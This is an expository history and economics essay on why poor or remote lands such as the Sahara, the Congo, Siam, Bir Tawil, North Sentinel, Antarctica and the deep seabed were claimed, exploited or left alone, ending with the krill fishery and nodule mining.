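Fashoda, a small post on the White Nile in what is now South Sudan, had almost no commercial value, but it lay upstream of Egypt. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882, largely to secure the Suez Canal and the route to India, and Egyptian farming depended entirely on the Nile. In 1893 a French engineer, Victor Prompt, suggested that a dam on the upper river could ruin Egypt's harvests. French officials hoped that a French post at Fashoda would force Britain to negotiate over Egypt.

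In 1896 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand set out from the Atlantic coast with a few French officers and about 120 West African soldiers. They took two years to cross the continent, carrying a steamer in pieces for part of the way, and reached Fashoda in July 1898. In September the British general Herbert Kitchener arrived with gunboats and a much larger force. He had just defeated the Sudanese army at Omdurman. For several weeks both countries prepared for war. France then ordered Marchand to leave, because it had no way to supply him and needed its strength against Germany.

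The two governments drew a boundary the following March. According to *Franco-British Interests in Africa*, a report of the time in Papers Past, Britain kept Bahr el-Ghazal and Darfur, west of the Nile, and France received Wadai, Bagirmi and Kanem, around Lake Chad. Farther south, Britain had declared a protectorate over Uganda, at the source of the White Nile, in 1894, and British taxpayers then paid more than £5 million for a railway to reach it.

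### Salisbury's "very light" land

In August 1890 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, settled several African disputes with France at once. France recognised Britain's protectorate over Zanzibar, and Britain recognised France's over Madagascar. They also agreed that France could have the land between its Mediterranean possessions and a line from Say, on the Niger, to Barruwa, on Lake Chad.

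Salisbury defended the agreement in the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 11 August 1890 vol 348 cc455-9*). He conceded that France seemed to have gained a great deal of territory, but said that one must judge land by its value as well as its extent. He described the Sahara as "what agriculturists would call 'very light' land". He added that neither country had explored it and that generations might pass before either did much with it.

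Salisbury kept the better land for Britain. The Royal Niger Company, a British trading firm with its own troops, had made treaties with the ruler of Sokoto, a large Muslim empire in what is now northern Nigeria. The treaties covered land well beyond where the company traded. Salisbury had the line bend north so that everything that "fairly belongs" to Sokoto would fall on the British side. Britain also became free to act in Bornu, west of Lake Chad, although the company had no treaty there.

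Officials in London did not know how far Sokoto extended. According to an 1898 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, surveyors found that its territory did not reach Say in the west or extend far beyond the town of Wurno in the north. A strict reading of the 1890 agreement would have put the French frontier close to the Sokoto capital, so Britain and France had to negotiate again.

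The Spectator replied to Salisbury within a week that the land's worthlessness was "after all, hypothesis". But in 1893 French colonial campaigners began to complain that their foreign minister had let Salisbury palm off worthless land on him. The Spectator's doubts proved justified more than sixty years later, in 1956, when French prospectors found large oil fields in the Algerian Sahara. France tried to keep the desert when Algeria negotiated its independence, and gave way only in the final talks. Uranium mining began in 1971 in the desert of Niger, also on the French side of Salisbury's line.

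### Trade or strategy

Historians disagree about why governments began to race for Africa. In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that British ministers took land in East Africa and on the Nile mainly to protect the routes to India, and that its commercial value mattered little. Others had stressed trade, and many of them thought that falling prices drove European merchants to ask their governments for protection.

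In *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?* (2018), Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer challenged the idea that the market was declining. They assembled new figures on African trade and calculated the terms of trade, the price of a region's exports relative to the price of its imports. These rose sharply between 1835 and 1885, as European factories bought more palm oil and peanuts for soap, candles and lubricants, then fell for most of the colonial period. West Africa also mattered far more to France's imperial trade than to Britain's, and the paper dates the peak of the terms of trade with France to the 1880s. France had the stronger commercial reason to move inland, and it took most of the West African interior.

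The timing supports a commercial motive for starting the race but does less to explain why it continued. Governments conquered most of the interior after 1885, while the prices that had made it attractive were falling. They may have expected prices to recover, or feared that rivals would act on the same expectation. Peanut prices cannot explain why governments claimed the Sahara, which exported little, or why Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda.

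In the 1890 agreement, rivalry pushed Britain and France to divide a region that neither had explored, and commercial value helped decide who got which part. Salisbury kept the farmland and markets of Sokoto for Britain and let France have the desert. When several claimants race for a territory, the poorest land may simply go to whichever bargained worst.

### Claimed but barely governed

European claims often changed little for local people for years. Britain obtained Darfur in the 1899 agreement, but its sultan, Ali Dinar, ruled it until an Anglo-Egyptian force invaded in 1916. France took about ten years to conquer Wadai. French troops reached the Tibesti mountains, in the north of present-day Chad, just before the First World War, withdrew in 1916 and did not return until around 1930.

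Even established colonies had few officials. In the late 1930s, roughly 400 British administrators governed some 20 million Nigerians, largely through local rulers who collected taxes. Colonial governments expected their territories to pay for themselves, so they concentrated on ports, mines, railways and land that grew crops for export.

People in poor districts thus kept much of their daily independence for a time, although they had lost it in law. This protection was weak because they no longer had any say over when it ended. Once a government held a recognised title, it could send troops whenever it found a use for the land, without having to race or bargain with a rival. In the Congo this happened within a few years.

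### The Congo before and after rubber

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State. He persuaded the other powers to recognise his rule over about 2.3 million square kilometres, more than seventy times the area of Belgium, by promising free trade and an end to the slave trade. His agents reached Katanga, in the south-east, in 1891, partly to keep it from Cecil Rhodes's British company. They killed Katanga's ruler, Msiri, and took the territory. Commercial copper smelting there did not begin until 1911.

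The colony lost money in its first years. Its main export was ivory, and its agents worked mostly along the rivers, where they also forced people to carry loads and supply food. Leopold spent much of his own fortune on the colony and in 1890 had to borrow 25 million francs interest-free from the Belgian government.

Wild rubber vines grew throughout the Congo's forests, but few buyers had wanted them. In 1888 John Dunlop patented an air-filled bicycle tyre, and demand for rubber soared. From 1891 Leopold's government claimed all "vacant" land, meaning everything outside villages and fields, along with the ivory and rubber on it. This let him exclude other traders from the forest while insisting that he was only selling his own property. Rubber exports rose from little more than 100 tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 tonnes in 1901.

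A man had to climb for the sap and might spend weeks in the forest to fill his quota, and no wage that Leopold was willing to pay would have drawn enough workers. His soldiers and the concession companies therefore took women and children hostage until the men brought in rubber, and burned villages that refused. Officers wanted proof that soldiers had not wasted cartridges on hunting, so soldiers cut off the right hands of the people they shot, and sometimes of living people. Collectors also killed many vines to fill their quotas, and then had to walk farther to find more.

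There was no census before the 1920s, so nobody knows how many people died. Estimates of the population loss run from about one million to ten million or more, mostly from hunger, disease and a fall in births rather than killings. Missionaries and the British consul Roger Casement publicised the abuses, and Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. Rubber plantations in South-East Asia were then coming into production. After 1910 they brought prices down, and wild rubber lost most of its market.

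Leopold had reason to hurry, because he could expect rubber plantations to undercut him once their trees matured, which takes several years. Like a whaler who cannot count on next year's whales, he gained nothing by sparing the vines or the people. The forest's low value had protected its inhabitants from intensive exploitation, and an invention elsewhere ended that protection within about five years. Leopold had no competitors inside his territory by then, so the worst violence occurred under a monopoly.

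### Ethiopia, Liberia and Siam

Ethiopia kept its independence by force. Italy claimed a protectorate over it under an 1889 treaty. The Italian text gave Italy control of Ethiopia's foreign relations, while the Amharic text only offered Italy's services. Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim. He had spent years buying modern rifles, including from Italy itself and from France and Russia, which did not want Italy to succeed. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, his army of perhaps 100,000 defeated an Italian force of under 20,000, killing around 6,000 men. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

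European rivalry had helped Menelik to arm, but he still needed a state that could raise and feed an army of that size. He used the same army to conquer large areas to the south, so Ethiopia also took part in dividing the region. The victory kept Italy out for about forty years. In 1935 Mussolini invaded with aircraft and poison gas, and Italy held the country until 1941.

Liberia had no such army. The American Colonization Society had founded it in the 1820s for free Black Americans, and it declared independence in 1847. The United States never made it a formal protectorate, but American diplomats signalled that they would object if a European power annexed it. This support protected Liberia's independence more than its land or income. Britain and France each took land that Liberia claimed along its borders. In 1912 Liberia accepted a loan that put an American in charge of its customs revenue,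 and in 1926 it leased up to a million acres to the American tyre company Firestone for a rubber plantation.

Siam, today's Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the Chao Phraya river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up the land east of the Mekong, in what is now Laos. Britain did not want French troops on the border of Burma, and France did not want British troops on the Mekong. In 1896 the two countries agreed that neither would send forces into the central Chao Phraya valley. A country that survives because two rivals each prefer it to a common border is called a buffer state.

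The agreement let both governments avoid the losses in the savanna example. It was easier to keep because there were only two parties, and each would have noticed at once if the other broke it. King Chulalongkorn was also reforming his government and kept trade open to both, so neither had to conquer the country to do business there.

In Siam, the most valuable land stayed independent, rather than the least valuable. Britain and France left alone the Chao Phraya valley, which held the capital, most of the people and the best rice land, but they kept taking the poorer edges. France acquired more provinces, now in Cambodia, in 1907, and Britain acquired four Malay states in 1909.

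### Bir Tawil

Outside Antarctica, the best-known land that no state claims is Bir Tawil, about 2,000 square kilometres of desert between Egypt and Sudan. In 1899 Britain, which controlled both countries, set the border along the 22nd parallel. In 1902 it drew a second, administrative line to suit the nomads who used the land. The new line put Bir Tawil under Egypt and a larger area to the east, the Hala'ib Triangle, under Sudan.

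The Hala'ib Triangle is roughly ten times as big as Bir Tawil and has a coast on the Red Sea. Egypt bases its claim to the triangle on the 1899 line, which puts Bir Tawil in Sudan. Sudan bases its claim on the 1902 line, which puts Bir Tawil in Egypt. If either country claimed Bir Tawil, it would be endorsing the line that gives Hala'ib to the other.

Bir Tawil is poor, but governments claim other poor deserts. It stays unclaimed because Egypt or Sudan would weaken its own claim to Hala'ib by claiming it. If the Hala'ib dispute ended, one of them would probably take Bir Tawil. People use the land even though no state owns it. Nomads have long grazed animals there, and gold prospectors now work the area without any government to license or restrain them.

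### Which countries escaped

A few famous exceptions are weak evidence for a general rule. *Who Was Colonized and When?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) examines whether and when western European powers colonised non-European countries around the world. Societies with longer histories of farming and of organised states, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become colonies, and those that did tended to be colonised later.

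Distance from the colonising powers, the disease environment and latitude also mattered, but these results depended more on which countries the researchers included. The results for early development held up under other measures of development and under statistical methods meant to rule out a hidden factor that explained both development and escape from colonisation.

The study did not measure how much each territory was worth to a coloniser, so it cannot rule out that low value offered some protection. But long-established states with farming and advanced technology were generally more valuable than thinly populated land, and they should have fallen first if low value had been the main protection. The study's results suggest that the ability to resist mattered more. That explanation fits Ethiopia and Siam, which had old states and settled farming, better than Liberia, which depended on a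 patron.

### Peoples who refuse contact

Some small societies without states or modern weapons have also stayed outside government control. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries. Survival, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, applies the term to peoples who avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. Nearly all know that outsiders exist, and many use metal tools they have traded for, taken or found. More than 95% live in the Amazon, 124 of them in Brazil. The others live in the Chaco forests of Paraguay and Bolivia, in Indonesia and West Papua, and on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands.

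The number of isolated groups is uncertain. Survival counts each separate group in Brazil but each whole people elsewhere, following local practice. Its estimate has risen from at least 70 in 2000 because the evidence has improved, so the totals don't show whether these populations are growing or shrinking. Governments recognise far fewer groups. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, lists 115 but has confirmed only 29 (Gonçalves, 2025, *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*). For all of South America, Mongabay's *Methods to recognize the Amazon’s isolated peoples* (2025) gives 188 records and 60 official recognitions.

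Many of these groups probably avoided the outside world rather than being overlooked by it. The rubber boom that devastated the Congo also reached the western Amazon, where traders enslaved and killed thousands of people. Survival thinks many of today's uncontacted groups descend from people who fled to the headwaters. Those people moved to places that were hard to reach, much as the last bowheads survived behind the ice, and stayed there because they remembered what contact had done to them.

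Remoteness still protects some of them. The largest concentration, about 26 groups, lives around the Javari Valley on the border between Brazil and Peru. Fábio Ribeiro, a former FUNAI official whom Gonçalves interviewed, thinks these groups are less vulnerable because their forest is still continuous. He worries more about those farther south and east, who live in patches of forest among farms, roads and mines.

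Law is the other protection. Until the 1980s Brazil sent teams to make contact with isolated peoples, but disease typically killed more than 80% of a newly contacted people. In 1987 the country adopted a policy of leaving isolated groups alone unless they seek contact. FUNAI, its Indigenous affairs agency, can bar outsiders from an area as soon as it has evidence of an isolated group there, and can later mark out the land permanently. José Carlos Meirelles, who guarded such territories for the government, said in 2010 that the peoples he had monitored for twenty years had grown in number.

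The law works only where someone enforces it. In Brazil, 36 groups live on land with no protected status. Ribeiro complains that officials must prove that a group exists before they can protect its land, while a developer need only state that nobody is there. In Peru, the government can open even recognised reserves to drilling, logging or mining by declaring this to be in the national interest. In the eastern Amazon, Guajajara volunteers have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads in the forest they share with uncontacted Awá people. Loggers and others have killed six of the volunteers. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that about 20 isolated Awá approached a Guajajara village in November 2026.

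Survival estimates that logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40%, drug gangs over 30% and agribusiness more than 20%, and that missionaries are trying to reach about one in six. Survival warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nothing changes. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizábal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said he lacked the information to endorse that forecast but agreed that the danger was acute. The figures for individual threats are Survival's own, but Grattan (2025), in *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, describes a similar combination of roads, miners and traffickers.

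Part of the pressure on isolated peoples comes from new uses for their land. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, companies are mining nickel, partly for electric-car batteries, in the forest where about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live. In Brazil, areas under review for rare-earth and other critical-mineral mining surround 80% of the 55 isolated groups in one survey. A FUNAI official told Gonçalves that these peoples live in "the last remaining strongholds of natural resources". One mine or road can be enough for such a group to lose its home, even if nobody wants the whole Amazon.

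### North Sentinel Island

The most isolated people of all live on North Sentinel, a forested island about the size of Manhattan in the Indian Ocean. AFP's *Inde* (2026) puts their number at 50 to 150. Britain set up a prison colony in 1858 on the main Andaman island, two hours away by boat, but never governed North Sentinel. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, seized two adults and four children from the island. The adults soon fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents.

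Indian officials visited repeatedly from the 1960s onwards. The islanders sometimes accepted coconuts but shot at parties that came too close, and in 1974 an arrow hit a filmmaker in the thigh. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau. Survival thinks this hostility probably saved them, since disease and violence destroyed most of the other Andaman peoples.

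The islanders' arrows could not stop the Indian government if it wanted to take North Sentinel Island. India instead bars everyone from coming within five kilometres and watches from a distance, a policy that officials call "eyes on, hands off". India gives up little by leaving the island alone, because it has no known minerals and is not worth building a harbour on. Public pressure also helped to bring about the policy, which India adopted only after campaigners had opposed its attempts at contact.

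The island's isolation has begun to attract intruders, much as rarity raises the price of an endangered animal. In 2025 an American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed briefly to film for YouTube and left a coconut and a can of soft drink on the beach. Diena.lt's *Influenceriai taikosi į izoliuotas gentis* reports that Survival is watching more than a dozen social media accounts that post about isolated peoples, with over 40 million followers combined. Fishermen also enter the closed waters illegally. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in the official visits between 1986 and 2004, told AFP that the island can no longer be kept isolated and that organised contact would be safer than leaving it to adventurers. Survival replies that the islanders have clearly refused contact and that contact elsewhere in the Andamans cut populations by up to 99%.

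India treats Great Nicobar, an island farther south in the same territory, differently. It is home to the Shompen, most of whom also refuse contact, but it lies near the main shipping route between the Indian Ocean and East Asia. The government has begun work there on a port, an airport, a power plant and a city, citing national security and the island's strategic importance. Thirty-nine genocide scholars wrote to the government in 2024 that the project would destroy the Shompen.

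## Antarctica and the deep seabed

India can leave North Sentinel Island alone partly because no rival wants it, whereas several countries competed for Antarctica. Seven governments claimed parts of the continent, and both superpowers built stations there during the Cold War. Yet no country has made a new claim since 1959, and nobody has ever opened a commercial mine there. Antarctica is the best modern evidence that rivals will sometimes leave a poor, remote place unexploited, although hunters severely depleted its seals and whales.

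### The fur seals of the South Shetlands

The British captain William Smith sighted the South Shetland Islands, north of the Antarctic Peninsula, in February 1819, and sealers were landing there within a year. The islands lie about 800 km beyond Cape Horn, across some of the world's roughest water, but several dozen British and American ships made the trip in the summer of 1820–21. Fur seals come ashore in dense crowds to breed, and a man could kill them with a club. James Weddell, a British captain who hunted there, estimated the catch in 1821 and 1822 at 320,000 skins. A few years later hardly any seals were left.

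Distance made the voyage expensive, but it added almost nothing to the cost of each seal once a crew had landed. No crew gained by sparing a mother, because the next crew would kill her. Weddell thought the islands could have supplied 100,000 skins a year if hunters had let mothers live until their pups could swim. He cited Lobos Island, off Uruguay, where the governor of Montevideo allowed sealing only at fixed times. His estimate was probably much too high. In the growth model from the first section, the largest catch a stock can sustain is rK/4. The fastest growth since recorded for this species is about 17% a year, so half a million seals could have supplied about 21,000 skins a year.

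Sealers came back in the 1870s, after some seals had returned, and cleared the beaches again. The species survived mainly on small islands off South Georgia and grew from there to more than a million animals in the twentieth century. *The Antarctic Treaty System* lists a 1972 convention on seals among the region's agreements. The convention protects fur seals completely and limits the catch of the much more numerous crabeater seal, which hardly anyone has tried to hunt commercially.

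### Seven claims

Governments began to claim the continent itself in 1908, when Britain wanted to license and tax the whalers.

| Claimant | Year | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1908 | 20°–80° W |
| New Zealand | 1923 | 160° E–150° W |
| France | 1924 | 136°–142° E |
| Australia | 1933 | 45°–136° E and 142°–160° E |
| Norway | 1939 | 20° W–45° E |
| Chile | 1940 | 53°–90° W |
| Argentina | 1943 | 25°–74° W |

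Britain, Chile and Argentina all claim the land between 53° and 74° west, which includes most of the Antarctic Peninsula, the mildest and most accessible part of the continent. No state claims the sector between 90° and 150° west, which covers more than 1.5 million square kilometres and is the largest unclaimed piece of land on Earth. It is very hard to reach by ship, which partly explains the lack of claims. Americans had also explored much of it, so other governments expected the United States to claim it, but the United States never did.

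Low value did not prevent a scramble for Antarctica. Norway made its claim in January 1939 to keep out a German expedition already on its way, much as European governments had claimed parts of Africa to keep out rivals. Britain set up secret bases on the Antarctic Peninsula in 1944, partly to defend its claim against Argentina. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The Soviet Union then built stations in the sector Australia claimed, and the United States built one at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet. Both superpowers refused to recognise anyone's claim and reserved the right to make their own.

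### The treaty of 1959

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington in December 1959: the seven claimants, the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. It took effect in June 1961. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, has fourteen articles, three of which contain its main provisions.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves existing territorial claims unchanged. Members keep their claims and any grounds they may have for making one, but they do not have to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) notes that the United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim".

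In the savanna example from the last section, Britain took loss-making land only to keep France out. Under a rule like Article IV, France could put a post on the savanna without gaining title to the land. Britain would lose little from the French post and could build one beside it at any time, so neither country would need to hurry.

Some manoeuvring continued under the article because governments think about what would happen if the treaty failed. In 1978 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth to the first person known to have been born in Antarctica, though the birth did not legally strengthen Argentina's claim. Governments that want a say in Antarctica's future also have a reason to build stations, because a country that joins the treaty later gets a vote only while it carries out "substantial scientific research" in Antarctica, for instance by running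 a station.

Under Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, countries may use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. They may not build military bases, hold manoeuvres or test weapons there, although soldiers may help with research. Article V also bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Article VII lets any country with a vote under the treaty appoint observers, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect every station and installation, as well as ships and aircraft unloading there. Each country must also give the others advance notice of its expeditions. Observers have carried out inspections since 1963, and American teams were visiting Soviet stations within a year. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection in most other arms negotiations until the 1980s, and probably accepted it in Antarctica because it had little there to hide.

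The Antarctic Treaty did not protect whales. Article VI preserves every country's rights on the high seas, and four of the twelve signatories were running whaling fleets in the Southern Ocean when it was signed.

### The minerals convention and the mining ban

The 1959 treaty has no article on minerals. Governments became interested after scientists drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of gas in the early 1970s and the price of oil soared. In 1977 the treaty countries urged their citizens not to prospect or mine until the governments had agreed on rules. They finished those rules in Wellington in June 1988, after six years of negotiation.

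The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* would have allowed mining under strict control. A commission would have had to agree unanimously to open an area before anyone could explore it in detail, and a separate committee would then have decided on each licence. According to its preamble, the regime had to be acceptable both to countries with claims and to countries that rejected all claims. The convention could take effect only if all seven claimants joined, so any one of them could block it.

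In early 1989 an Argentine supply ship sank near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula and spilled fuel, and two months later the *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. On 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention and wanted a ban on mining instead. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in August, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. Maritime Professional also credits years of campaigning by environmental groups for a "World Park Antarctica". No country ratified the convention.

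The replacement took less than a year to negotiate. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, designates Antarctica as "a natural reserve, devoted to peace and science". Article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol took effect in January 1998, after all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 had ratified it.

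Many people believe that the mining ban expires in 2048. It does not, and the treaty countries passed a resolution in 2016 partly to correct that mistake, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). Until 2048, all the voting countries, now 29, would have to agree to lift the ban. From then on, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol. An amendment would have to pass three tests:

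- a majority of the parties must adopt it, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, which means at least 20 of them;
- three-quarters of the countries that have a vote when the amendment is adopted must ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group;
- binding rules on mining must already be in force, and they must protect the positions that countries hold on claims under Article IV.

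Under the second test, Australia, for example, will keep its veto after 2048, while the three countries that gained a vote after 1991 (Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia) will lose theirs. The protocol lets any country withdraw on two years' notice if a conference adopts an amendment that hasn't taken effect within three years. But a government that wanted to mine couldn't use this exit alone, because it would first need the support of 20 of the 1991 countries.

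### Why nobody has mined Antarctica

Miners stayed away from Antarctica long before the mining ban took effect in 1998. From 1959 to 1977, there was not even a voluntary rule against mining. No company is known to have found a deposit there that it could mine at a profit.

Comparing Antarctica with Greenland helps separate the effect of law from the effect of ice. Greenland belongs to a recognised state, has licensed mining for decades and has no equivalent of the Madrid Protocol's mining ban. Ice covers about four-fifths of the island, and its mines have all been on the ice-free coast. Antarctica's ice averages about 2 km thick and leaves less than 1% of the land bare, and supply ships can reach most of the coast for only a few months a year. If nobody tries to mine under Greenland's ice, the ban is probably not what prevents mining under Antarctica's.

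The sea is a harder case because companies have drilled for oil in Arctic waters, and Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) mentions reports that Russia has identified vast oil reserves in the Weddell Sea. But nobody has drilled to confirm those reserves, and icebergs there can scrape the seabed hundreds of metres down. The oil price also collapsed in 1986, two years before the minerals convention and five before the ban, so governments gave up little by signing.

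High costs and low value can explain the lack of mines in Antarctica much better than the lack of armies and new claims. Seven governments had claimed land there without expecting a profit, and three of them had sent armed men to defend it. The Cold War explains more of the later restraint. The United States could have claimed the remaining sector in the 1950s, but the Soviet Union would probably have responded with its own claim. Each preferred an Antarctica open to both over one where the other might build a missile base, much as Britain and France had preferred an independent Siam to a common border.

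The superpowers' stalemate explains why governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 better than why they have kept to it. The arrangement did not weaken when the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments had adopted the mining ban two months earlier, Russia ratified it in 1997, and nobody has tried to overturn it.

The small number of countries may also have helped, since twelve governments can bargain and watch one another more easily than a hundred. But small numbers are not enough. Only a handful of countries hunted whales in the Antarctic after the Second World War, yet the Soviet fleet hid a third of its worldwide catch. Foreign inspectors were not regularly on board until 1972. A crew far out at sea could hide a dead whale much more easily than a government could hide a mine or an airbase, which takes years to build and needs regular supply ships.

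A second weakness of small groups is that their rules don't bind outsiders. In the mid-1990s, boats flying the flags of countries outside the Antarctic agreements poached Patagonian toothfish, an expensive fish, from the Southern Ocean. By official estimates, they caught more than the licensed boats in some years. The poaching declined after members refused to import toothfish without papers showing where it was caught.

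Mutual inspection has probably helped to keep soldiers out of Antarctica, because it lets governments see that their rivals are not cheating. It is impossible to say yet whether inspection could also keep miners out, because no country has had a good enough reason to cheat. Testing this requires a resource worth taking, such as Antarctic krill.

### Krill

Krill are shrimp-like animals up to about 6 cm long that gather in enormous swarms. Whales, seals and penguins eat them. Fishing companies sell them mainly as feed for farmed fish and as omega-3 supplements. A Soviet fleet built up the fishery in the 1970s, and the total catch reached about 528,000 tonnes in 1981–82. When the Soviet Union collapsed and stopped paying for the fleet, the catch fell by more than two-thirds within two years.

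A treaty of 1980 set up the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, or CCAMLR, which has 27 members and makes decisions by consensus. Its scientists set the krill limit with a computer model, as CCAMLR (2025) explains. They simulate 20 years of fishing many times over, with random variation in the starting stock and in the number of young krill, and calculate two fishing rates:

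- the rate at which the spawning stock has a 10% chance of ever dropping below 20% of its unfished size;
- the rate at which the stock, in the middle of the range of simulations, ends the 20 years at 75% of its unfished size.

They then apply the lower rate. The commission aims to leave 75% of the krill but only 50% of fish that few other animals depend on, so the krill rule reserves the difference for predators. An open-access fleet could leave far less krill, because krill swarm.

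The method gave a rate of 9.3%. For an estimated 60.3 million tonnes of krill in the south-west Atlantic, where the fleets fish, this means a limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year. But under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024), fleets may not take more than 620,000 tonnes, about 1% of the stock, until members agree on how to divide the larger limit among smaller areas. This "trigger level" is the sum of the highest catches reported from each of four subareas when the commission chose it.

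Another rule, Measure 51-07, spread this smaller catch across four subareas. From 2009, fleets could take no more than 25% of the trigger level from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, 45% from each of two other subareas and 15% from the fourth. The shares add up to 130%, so fleets had some choice of where to fish but could not take the whole catch from one place. This mattered because penguins feeding chicks can travel only a limited distance from the colony, so a fleet that takes only 1% of an ocean's krill can still compete with them for the swarms near their nests.

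Measure 51-07 would expire unless members renewed it, and in 2024 China and Russia blocked the renewal, according to Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024). In the next season the catch reached 620,000 tonnes for the first time. The commission closed the season in August instead of at the end of November, as PBS's *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure* (2025) reports. Some observers blame the lapse of the rule, which had required captains to leave the richest grounds once they had caught their share there. Fleets were also growing. China added a fifth large trawler in 2025, and Chavez-Molina and colleagues (cited by Mongabay) found that China heavily subsidises its distant-water fleet.

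At the commission's meeting in October 2025, Norway proposed raising the limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, and the European Union and others proposed a replacement for Measure 51-07. Both proposals failed. Russia and China again vetoed new protected areas, including a large one around the Antarctic Peninsula that Chile and Argentina had first proposed in 2017.

The next season closed on 12 August 2026, more than three months early (Walters, 2026, *The krill crisis*). The fleets have one joint catch limit and no national shares, so they have the same reason to race as the Antarctic whalers had. Norway's Aker, which takes most of the catch, told The Fish Site (2026) that the closure showed the rules were working. The UN's food agency had recently praised fisheries management in the region and rated all 15 stocks it had assessed there as sustainable, but the commission's own scientists had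 called the concentration of fishing "not precautionary" (The Fish Site, 2026). These judgements are compatible, because the agency was assessing whole stocks and the scientists were worried about particular feeding grounds.

The commission met again in October 2026 and again failed to agree on krill rules or protected areas. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, counts this as the tenth year in a row without a new reserve. Norway's attempt to raise the catch also failed again, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). China proposed a reserve in East Antarctica, but also proposed limiting the size and duration of all reserves and allowing fishing in some. Russia's fisheries institute, quoted in Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, objected to linking krill rules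 with the proposed peninsula reserve, saying this would cut catches from January to April, the best fishing months. Many members agreed to keep negotiating about the peninsula reserve before the next meeting, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* (2026).

The limit on the total catch has held so far, although it did not stop the fleets until 2025. It survived the deadlock that ended Measure 51-07 because it has no expiry date. Because every member must agree to a decision, a single member can end a temporary rule by refusing to renew it, and can also block changes to a permanent one. This is why it matters so much that the mining ban is also permanent and does not lapse in 2048. However, if krill became valuable enough, a country could leave the commission, which takes about a year, and fish without its limits.

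### Metal on the seabed

In the 1870s the crew of the British research ship *Challenger* dredged up potato-sized lumps from the deep ocean floor. These polymetallic nodules contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. They lie loose on the mud at depths of 4,000 to 6,000 metres, most densely in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. They grow only a few millimetres in a million years, so a mined field will not recover on any human timescale.

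In the 1960s some engineers expected nodule mining to become profitable within a couple of decades. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, feared that the few countries with the technology would take the seabed for themselves. In 1967 he proposed that it should be the "common heritage of mankind", and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes that principle. Under the convention, no state may claim any part of the seabed beyond national waters. A company can mine there only with a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which the convention's members run jointly, and must pay the Authority a share of the proceeds.

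The rules reserve some mining sites for poorer countries. A company from a rich country can apply for a contract by proposing an area large enough for two mines and dividing it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one part to keep for developing countries and gives the company the other. Because the company doesn't know which part it will get, it has no reason to make one worse than the other. The convention thus tried to turn an open-access resource into common property before anyone had started to exploit it.

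The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because it objected to the mining rules. Other industrial countries also wanted the rules changed, and the members revised them in 1994, but the Senate has never approved the convention. In 1980, before the convention was ready, Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act to license American companies in the meantime. The ocean agency NOAA issued four exploration licences under the Act in 1984. Two are still active and belong to the defence company Lockheed Martin, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

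In the late 1970s several international groups of companies tested equipment in the Pacific and raised hundreds of tonnes of nodules. From 1984 American licences gave some of them a route to commercial mining, but they dropped their plans as metal prices fell, and nobody mined the nodules commercially. The legal dispute probably deterred some investors, but companies have failed in undisputed waters too. Papua New Guinea licensed Nautilus Minerals in 2011 to mine metal deposits on the country's seabed, and the company went bankrupt in 2019 before mining any commercially.

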